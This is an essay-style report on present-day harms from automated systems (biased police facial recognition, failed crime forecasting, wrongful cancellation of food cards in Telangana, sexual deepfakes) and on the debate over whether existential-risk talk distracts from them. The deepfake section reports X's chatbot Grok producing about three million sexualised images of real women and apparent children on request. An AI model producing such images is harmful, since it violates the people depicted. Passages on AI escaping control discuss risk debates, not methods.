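At that setting, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false candidate, compared with one in 2,500 for a white person. The laboratory stressed that the bias appeared in "a limited set of circumstances". Police forces had known of the bias for more than a year and had successfully lobbied against a measure that reduced it, because the measure gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*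 (2025). The Home Office has responded that it bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The laboratory measured wrong candidates, which trained operators then review, rather than wrongful arrests. In the United States, people have traced some arrests to such errors. Robert Dillon sued three Florida law-enforcement agencies in June 2026 over his arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited. He is one of 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested because of such errors, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Another, Randal Reid, spent nearly a week in jail and received $200,000 from a Louisiana sheriff's office, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports. The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never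 learn that software picked him out. Without the number of searches, though, 15 cases are weak evidence of how often the technology leads to a wrongful arrest.

Live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a police watchlist, has fared better in court. In February 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge because the system had matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he would not give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, head of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the police to court and lost in April 2026, according to the High Court of Justice's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

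The challenge concerned only whether a policy that the police adopted seven months after they stopped Thompson left officers too much discretion. The judges did not decide whether the technology works or whether the police had treated Thompson lawfully. The claimants did not bring a separate discrimination claim, and Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the court's remark that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted".

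The evidence of bias in live systems is also weaker. An earlier test by the same laboratory found that the London police's live system had very few false positives, with no significant variation by race, age or sex, as long as the police kept the threshold at 0.6 or above. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, welcomed the test. Both tests can be correct, because the two systems use different databases and settings. Campaigners therefore have good evidence against particular systems at particular thresholds, but not against facial recognition in general.

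Face matching relies on machine learning, but a program with this single skill falls outside the British government's definition of frontier AI.

### Predictive policing

In October 2023 The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, published a test of software that used past crime reports to forecast where and when particular crimes would occur. Its journalists compared 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with the crimes that people later reported. Fewer than 100 predictions were right, or under 0.5 per cent.

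This is good evidence that the product failed, but poor evidence that it hurt anyone, because Plainfield's police told the journalists that they had hardly used it. Critics worry that a department which followed such forecasts would send officers back to neighbourhoods it already patrolled heavily, record more crime there and so generate more forecasts for the same streets. This is plausible, especially where police have long concentrated on Black or poor areas, but the Plainfield figures do not test it. The software was a statistical model of crime reports, again far from frontier AI.

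### Wrongful loss of food aid in Telangana

Poor families in the Indian state of Telangana can use a food security card to buy rice for one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 on the market. In 2016 the state began giving officials the results of Samagra Vedika, a program that combines each resident's records from as many as 30 government databases. The databases spell names and addresses differently, so the program estimates how likely two records are to belong to the same person and joins them if the score passes a cut-off. Simple rules then apply to the combined profile, such as the rule that a family with a car cannot have a card.

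Amnesty International (2024) explains that a loose cut-off causes the program to merge strangers' records and exclude eligible families, while a strict one causes it to miss duplicates and fraud. A state that buys such software to save money has a reason to prefer a loose cut-off.

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation published with Al Jazeera, describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. An algorithm confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the algorithm if they gave reasons, but they rejected her application. After she traced the car's real owner, the officials admitted the error but refused her again, saying her family earned too much. The journalists found this to be untrue.

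Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in person, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*. By July the state had processed 205,734 applications for a new check and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5 per cent. Officials had previously claimed that the program linked a car or a house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

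The journalists treat 7.5 per cent as the minimum share of cards that the state wrongly cancelled, but the figures do not support this. Only about a quarter of the affected households applied for a check, and they may have been more likely than the others to have a good case. But the checks may have repeated old mistakes, as Bee's experience suggests. Some cancellations predate the program, and the state used 17 criteria, so not every wrongful cancellation was the program's fault. The evidence supports the conclusion that the state wrongly excluded thousands of families, but it is not enough to calculate an error rate for the software.

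Amnesty International's researchers planned to test EntityMatch, the commercial product that Samagra Vedika is built on, by running invented records through it, but they gave up after a year because access cost too much. The state had refused to release the source code, saying that the supplier, Posidex, had rights over it, and Posidex did not answer Amnesty's letter. *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, Amnesty's response to the 2026 summit, says that the organisation "documented" the exclusion of thousands of people in 2024. But its 2024 study took the evidence of exclusion from journalists and contributed the technical explanation.

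The state's information-technology secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, defended the program by saying the old system of home visits was opaque and bred corruption. That may be true, and no one has measured how many eligible families the old system turned away. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state was still using the program to issue new cards in January 2024. The South First's *No bribes, no brokers* reports that a new state government distributed more than 560,000 cards in July 2025, which its ministers said ended an 11-year wait. Other Indian states run comparable systems. Rebelo's *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (2025) describes a family database in Haryana that marked living people as dead.

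### Sexual deepfakes

Neither statement mentioned faked sexual images, although Kamala Harris did in her London speech that week. This harm has grown quickly since then because image and video generators have made such material cheap and easy to produce. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of it in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but hardly all of it.

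Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people who do not exist, so the number of real victims is unknown.

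This is the only harm in this section that clearly involves a frontier developer. Grok belongs to xAI, one of the nine companies in the Bletchley testing agreement, but the agreement did not cover images of this kind. Many "nudify" apps run on older, smaller image generators that anyone can download.

### Did these harms belong at a summit on frontier AI?

Defenders of the Bletchley agenda can point out that the systems in Amsterdam, Massachusetts, London, Plainfield and Telangana were outside its scope. They were narrow programs or sets of rules, and several were in use before modern chatbots existed. A student lender's points system would have been an unusual topic for a meeting about the next generation of language models.

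The cases also partly support the government's argument that other institutions were already dealing with such harms. The Dutch authority used a law that has applied since 2018, and India's Supreme Court acted without any AI-specific law. Massachusetts told companies in 2024 that its existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. The British case is less reassuring, because the police kept using a biased system while the responsible regulator did not know about the bias.

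The record partly supports the critics' reply that today's harms and tomorrow's need the same institutions and laws. Amnesty could not inspect Samagra Vedika because a company controlled the software, and outside researchers face the same obstacle with frontier models. The National Physical Laboratory found the police software's bias by testing it independently, and governments set up AI safety institutes to do similar work on chatbots. Earnest must now keep an inventory of its lending models and test them every year, as well as whenever it updates one or an employee raises a credible complaint. A government could impose almost identical duties on OpenAI or Anthropic.

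Enforcement of this kind is slow, however. Six years passed between the French drivers' complaint and the fine, while Donelan had expected the next frontier models within six months. Enforcement also comes after the harm is done. A regulator can compensate a suspended driver or restore a food card, but no fine would repair the damage from an engineered pandemic. The compulsory testing that the guests demanded would address this. They wanted it at every stage of development and compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which regulators check before anyone uses them. Of all their proposals, testing before release would do the most against both kinds of harm.

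## How could a focus on existential risk crowd out present-day harms?

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present-day harms. Critics of the Bletchley summit usually made it in a sentence or two, but it has several steps, and people who reject it disagree about which one fails. In full, it runs:

1. Public attention, research money, time at official meetings and lawmakers' effort are all limited.
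2. Talk of existential risk uses up some of these resources that would otherwise have gone to present-day harms.
3. Governments and companies therefore do less about present-day harms than they would have done.
4. Present-day harms have the stronger claim on the resources.
5. Governments should therefore give less of them to existential risk.

It is a question of fact whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present-day harms, but judging whether that is justified also depends on values and on how likely a catastrophe is. A minister could admit that a summit on loss of control took time away from benefit claimants and still defend holding it.

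The crowding-out argument can hold even if existential risk is real, although many critics who make it also believe the risk is imaginary. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, lists both the complaint that existential risk "crowds out more concrete and broadly relevant AI harms" and the different claim that takeover scenarios are speculative.

### Early statements

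Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that the pause letter had cited, replied to the letter on 31 March 2023 in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but thought it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and concentrated power in a few hands.

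Their claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms went too far, since the letter raised propaganda, lost jobs and legal liability. Their argument about responsibility was better. They argued that describing software as a powerful mind makes the software seem responsible for what happens, when the blame belongs to whoever built and deployed it. This would matter even if attention were unlimited, since a government worried about controlling machines might overlook the employer who chose to let a machine fire people.

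In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to risks that experts had been describing for years. The journal Nature took up the argument in a June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that these stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Because the second complaint is about who gets to speak, it could be justified even if talk of extinction took no attention away from present-day harms.

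Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the most detailed popular version of this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in February 2024. They argued that company laboratories publish alarming research that outsiders cannot check, campaigners who fear extinction repeat it, and regulators then turn to imaginary scenarios, while the companies offer "toothless" voluntary commitments. Hanna and Bender wanted regulators to rely instead on independent research, including social science about policing and poverty.

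Their case rested partly on a low opinion of the technology. They compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". Models have since become far more capable, so that part is weaker now than it was in 2024, but their point about who pays for the research does not depend on it. Bender has kept to her view of the companies' motives. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her from a BBC article that May, where she described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

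### Public attention, money and talent

Talk of extinction could reduce public attention to present-day harms only if people have a fairly fixed amount of concern about AI. News about extinction would also have to replace news about harms such as wrongful arrests, and the lost concern would have to be strong enough that it would otherwise have led a government to act. But alarm about extinction might make people take every AI problem more seriously. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey experiment provides evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present-day harms, but does not settle how it affects official agendas, funding and regulators.

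Spending on one cause takes money from another only if both draw on the same budget. A foundation that funds AI research because it fears extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics, rather than on reducing bias in lending. Public money is easier to redirect. The British government could have given its taskforce's £100 million to the regulators responsible for police facial recognition and automated dismissal, but it might not have done so anyway, given its light-touch approach to regulation.

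Similarly, a specialist in AI control reduces research on discrimination only if she would otherwise have studied it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Classified by keyword, 2,874 dealt only with safety, 2,959 only with ethics (bias, accountability and similar subjects) and 609 with both. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people who were both in safety or both in ethics.

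The nearly equal numbers give no sign that safety has driven out ethics at these conferences. But they can't show how many ethics papers people would have written without the interest in safety, and they don't measure salaries or grants. The separation between the camps suggests that few established researchers switch between them, but co-authorship is only indirect evidence of that.

Competition for students and early-career officials is more plausible. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report a complaint that people worried about extinction have been better at recruiting on campuses and getting sympathisers into influential jobs. They add that some in the other camp deny any imbalance of resources.

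### Places on official agendas

A summit agenda is the clearest case of a limited resource, because a two-day meeting has only so many hours. For example, the organisers of an imaginary summit with eight sessions might plan to spend two each on work, welfare, credit and policing. If they then give three sessions to loss of control over AI, present-day harms get five sessions instead of the eight they would have had.

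| What the organisers do | Sessions on present-day harms without the new topic | Sessions with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep eight sessions and replace three | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Extend the programme to eleven sessions | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Run eleven sessions, some at the same time, and ministers attend all three new ones but only eight in total | 8 | 5 with ministers present | 3 |
| Replace three sessions, but use two of the new ones for testing rules that cover both kinds of risk | 8 | 7 | 1 |
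| Hold the summit only because of the new topic, with two of its eight sessions on present-day harms | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If a summit with eight sessions, all on present-day harms, adds three on existential risk, the share on present-day harms falls from 100 to 73 per cent, although no session has been cut. Critics who measure shares will therefore sometimes see a loss where there is none. But ministers cannot attend two sessions at once, so added sessions can still compete for their time. A session on existential risk takes attention away from present-day harms when ministers would otherwise have spent that time on those harms and the session's subject does not help with both.

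Bletchley held a single roundtable on harm to society. Critics compare Bletchley with a summit on the same dates with a wider agenda, and by that comparison they lost several sessions to the focus on frontier AI. But without the fear of extinction there might have been no summit at all, and compared with that, even one roundtable was a gain. The critics' comparison is better for later summits, because by then governments had agreed to keep meeting.

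Swoboda and colleagues defend Bletchley's agenda by comparing the summit to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is only partly fair, because habitat loss has United Nations summits of its own, whereas the British government left bias to existing bodies such as the OECD.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to bind them so that the rules work to their advantage. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how it could happen. The experts feared an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gives some goals too much weight and neglects others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence.

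*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on the risks of legislating for new technology, explains that regulatory capture is a particular danger with AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms have most of the money. These reasons apply to a law on hiring software as much as to one on frontier models, so they call for caution about both.

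In the distraction argument, capture means that companies get lawmakers to regulate hypothetical future models instead of products already on sale. This can happen only if companies want the exchange and have enough influence to get it, lawmakers treat one set of rules as a substitute for the other, and the new rules cost the companies less. For example, a law requiring lenders to test their software for bias costs them money as soon as it takes effect, while a law that applies only to models more powerful than any yet built costs companies nothing today.

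Events in Britain partly fit this account, since ministers secured voluntary tests of future models without introducing a bill on regulators' duties. But the light-touch policy came first, so talk of extinction probably did not cause it, though it may have made the policy easier to defend. Swoboda and colleagues summarise a similar argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, that political leaders use existential risk to distract from their failures on present problems.

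Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument. They divide it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who favour self-regulation, company publicity that focuses on the future, and laws that do the same. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present-day harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about regulation, usually by playing down the risks.

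The paper's best evidence concerns legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, objecting partly that it ignored smaller ones. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that American politicians did not simply give up rules for today's products in return for rules about the future, but they are not evidence about Britain. The paper's comparison with tobacco is weaker, because an AI company may attract investors by saying its product is powerful enough to end the world, whereas a cigarette company would gain nothing from such a claim. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

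Some companies have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at Bletchley. Strict rules on powerful models could bind both companies, so they have an interest in this argument. A company's interest in an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether the argument is right, and governments that listened only to Clegg and Gomez would also be open to industry capture.

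Rules for models and rules for their uses may also work better together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study a company that builds a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a specific use. In this analysis, weak safety rules for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, while suitable standards for both companies produce better safety and performance than regulating neither or only one. The result does not apply to software that isn't built on a general model, such as the program that excluded families from food aid in Telangana.

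### Does a small chance of catastrophe justify the attention?

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks critics such as *Nature*'s editors have overlooked a basic rule of safety. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100.

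Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident, and he would not accept a higher risk of a disaster that threatened the whole species. People who want to set existential risk aside therefore carry the heavier burden of proof. They would need to be almost certain they were right, and he does not think Nature has the expertise for that.

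One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, even a very unlikely one. Price replies that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022).

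Price shows that governments should not ignore existential risk, but not how much of a summit it deserves. That depends heavily on the probability of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a one in 1,000 chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths. At one in ten million, Price's aviation standard, the expected number is 800. Both numbers justify some attention, but only the first would obviously justify putting the subject ahead of the harms that AI already causes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that examines the case for AI catastrophe, similarly argues that doubts about the likelihood of catastrophe make work on immediate harms relatively more attractive.

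Priority also depends on urgency and on what governments can do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres. If they did not, the threat was less pressing than the war in Ukraine or climate change. But preparation can be urgent even when the danger is not immediate. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, point out that twenty years is little time to build international institutions. Governments, however, already know how to make a benefits office check its decisions, and money spent on that has a more certain effect than money spent on controlling a machine that does not exist yet.

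### Do the two concerns share causes and remedies?

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect its signatures, answered the charge of distraction in TIME magazine by arguing that present and future harms have the same roots. One root is that developers cannot reliably make AI do what they intend. An American health system designed software to give care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending as a measure of need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the software discriminated against them. The other root is competition without accountability, which leads organisations to deploy systems before checking them. Brauner and Chan's example is the Dutch tax authority, which relied on automated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

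Brauner and Chan propose four remedies, and these are not equally useful to both sides:

- Independent audits, which the civil-society guests at Bletchley had also demanded, would help both sides most.
- Human oversight of important decisions would protect a driver from automatic dismissal, and it would also limit what an advanced system could do alone.
- More public money for research into safety and social effects could serve both concerns, depending on how funders divided it.
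- Public control over computing power and data would mostly affect the largest models. Monitoring big data centres would do nothing about a lender's points system.

They concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. So even if their argument is right, adding existential risk to an agenda would still take some attention from present-day harms, though less than if the work never overlapped.

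### Can present-day harms add up to an existential one?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues that present-day harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes two routes. In the decisive one, a very advanced system causes a sudden disaster, as when a machine told to make paperclips uses all the world's resources to make them. In the accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over years, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

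In her illustration, manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and rights violations all grow worse together. Then an AI-driven cyber-attack shuts down power grids on three continents, and financial markets that AI has already made unstable collapse. After years of faked media, people no longer believe official information, so governments cannot restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single system in the story is intelligent enough to threaten humanity.

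One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but the world recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie, so her scenario shows that such a catastrophe is conceivable but not how likely it is.

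Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim. They use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes another catastrophe more likely or harder to survive, even if it may not destroy humanity itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They argue that present-day and near-term AI may have a similar effect by encouraging an arms race between states, giving companies more power relative to governments, expanding surveillance and corrupting public information. On this account, AI needs no future breakthrough to add to existential risk, but it is one contributor among many.

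If either account is right, a summit session on disinformation or mass surveillance is also a session on existential risk, so the two concerns compete less for time. This is not true of every harm. A Telangana family's wrongful loss of its food card is a serious injustice, but it is hard to see how it makes global collapse more likely. Campaigners who defended such families only on grounds of existential risk would have to rank them below the victims of more dangerous systems.

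Kasirzadeh avoids this ranking by recommending central, international control of the most advanced AI, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. Many of those bodies would be the regulators that the civil-society critics wanted to strengthen.

### The converse worry

People who fear catastrophe can make the reverse argument, that a focus on present-day harms distracts from existential risk. Bristow and colleagues report these people's concern that working only on present-day harms would be like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic. If a summit with eight sessions on loss of control gave three of them to welfare and policing, existential risk would lose three sessions, unless the programme grew or the subjects overlapped. The reverse argument is more persuasive to anyone who thinks extinction is likely, because extinction could not be put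 right afterwards.

Much of the disagreement comes from two sources that have little to do with agendas. Bristow and colleagues identify the first as how likely people think AI is to escape human control, which one camp expects eventually and the other considers negligible for the foreseeable future. The second is a moral difference. People who worry about extinction tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while their critics tend to give priority to people who are already badly off. Someone who holds the critics' values but expects AI to escape control soon might still support a summit like Bletchley, because extinction would kill the poor too.

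In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn that tying AI safety to existential risk could lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. It could also exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does.

### What should "AI safety" cover?

The British government defined AI safety broadly, but its summit was narrow. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find a similar gap among researchers. Many accept what the paper calls the Safety Conception, which includes in the field any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. In practice, they often follow the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems.

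The choice of definition influences which projects win funding and which experts governments invite to discuss AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition because they expect it would lead funders and officials to judge each project on its merits, and so reduce harm more effectively. They conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include researchers who study bias and privacy as well as those who study catastrophe.

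Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support the broad definition with a review of 383 papers on AI safety, found in a search that ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Many of the papers studied current systems, and the largest group dealt with errors caused by messy or unusual data. The search terms, which included "robust", favoured this kind of engineering, and the review left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review shows that AI safety was never only about extinction, but it gives little evidence of how far researchers had studied dismissal by algorithm or wrongful loss of benefits.

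Even the broad definition omits some of what the civil-society critics wanted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions of power and legitimacy, and they treat accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people AI has already harmed. Under their definition, the unions' demand to be included is not about AI safety, and neither, for the most part, is compensation for a driver whom an app wrongly dismissed.

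In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues that governments and corporations dominate the discussion of AI safety, and that the label can give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety". For example, a benefits program could pass every technical test and still take food from eligible families because officials had chosen a cut-off that saved money.

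## Has talk of existential risk been shown to draw attention from present harms?

Researchers have directly tested one part of the distraction argument, that alarm about extinction makes ordinary people care less about present-day harms, and found little sign that it does. There seems to be no comparable test on ministers, officials, journalists or funders, who decide what summits discuss and which work gets money. For them the evidence consists of counts of articles, speeches, research papers and grants, which can show whether present-day harms got less attention or money but not why.

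### Three experiments with 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that the two University of Zurich political scientists ran between February and June 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose the most convenient results afterwards.

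Each participant joined one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its present-day harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

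Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present-day harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three kinds of question:

- **Capability:** how likely is AI to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it?
- **Likelihood:** how likely is the problem to occur within the next ten years?
- **Impact:** how significant would the problem be if it did occur?

In February, the researchers asked 3,000 Americans about capability alone. They decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about those two separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions, partly to see whether the earlier results would repeat.

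Headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present-day harms. The table gives their effects on those ratings. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many will produce some striking results by luck, so they also calculated an adjusted P value that allows for this. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

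| Experiment | Rating of present-day harms | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| May | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| May | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| June | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
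| June | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| June | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, so people who had just read about extinction rated present-day harms slightly higher, if anything. Only the February increase remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

In May, the rated impact of present-day harms fell by 0.42 points, for example from 8 to about 7.6, as the distraction argument predicts. The adjusted P value missed the usual threshold by only a thousandth, which is not a good reason to dismiss the result. A better reason to doubt it is that the fall did not reappear in June, when Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Judging by the published P value, the June estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 in that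 sample is very unlikely. But half the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June experiment would have missed the effect if British readers react differently.

In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present-day harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

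The paper's title is slightly stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, praised the paper and wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the experiments measured, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments. He thought the feared distraction had not happened in either case, because campaigners on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's work.

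### What a survey experiment can say about ministers

The participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same sitting, whereas a minister hears about a risk for months from advisers, company executives and foreign governments. Participants could also rate both extinction and biased hiring software 9 out of 10, but a minister with one speech to give or one bill to introduce has to choose between them. In some of the experiments, participants also ranked the risks, which is closer to a minister's choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

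The comparison with a group that read nothing is also imperfect. Outside the laboratory, stories about extinction may replace stories about present-day harms, but in the experiments they replaced nothing. The questions reminded participants of present-day harms even if the headlines had not.

The experiments may also have run too late to detect an effect. By February 2024, the control group and the other participants had all lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had already reduced everyone's concern about discrimination equally, the experiments would have found no difference between the groups.

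If, as these results suggest, voters who hear about extinction risk still care about bias and lost jobs, a government that neglects those issues can't blame this on voters losing interest.

### Which risks people put first

Other surveys also find that nearer harms worry people most. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers given by 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 3 per cent named existential risk and 4.5 per cent named bias. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). When the researchers chose from a list of harms, their top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, which were also the British public's top three in a 2023 official survey.

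The 3 per cent figure understates researchers' concern about catastrophe. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and instructions, which underlies many fears about extinction. Respondents also named only their greatest worry, so the figure leaves out anyone who worries about catastrophe but worries more about something else. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

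AI Impacts' *FAQ* also criticises the sample. It defends a rival survey that asks researchers how probable extinction is, and gives O'Donovan's response rate as 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for the rival survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent. The two figures for their survey differ because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started it, but only 4,260 were included in the analysis. Both rates are low, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

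Experts who specialise in AI risk give a more mixed answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them chose the three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyber-attacks (26.8 per cent of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5) and disinformation (22.1). The first was on Bletchley's main agenda, and the second was one of the open letter's complaints.

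*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children did most to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did least. It concludes that campaigns built around extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization". If so, such campaigns would struggle to draw public attention away from present harms.

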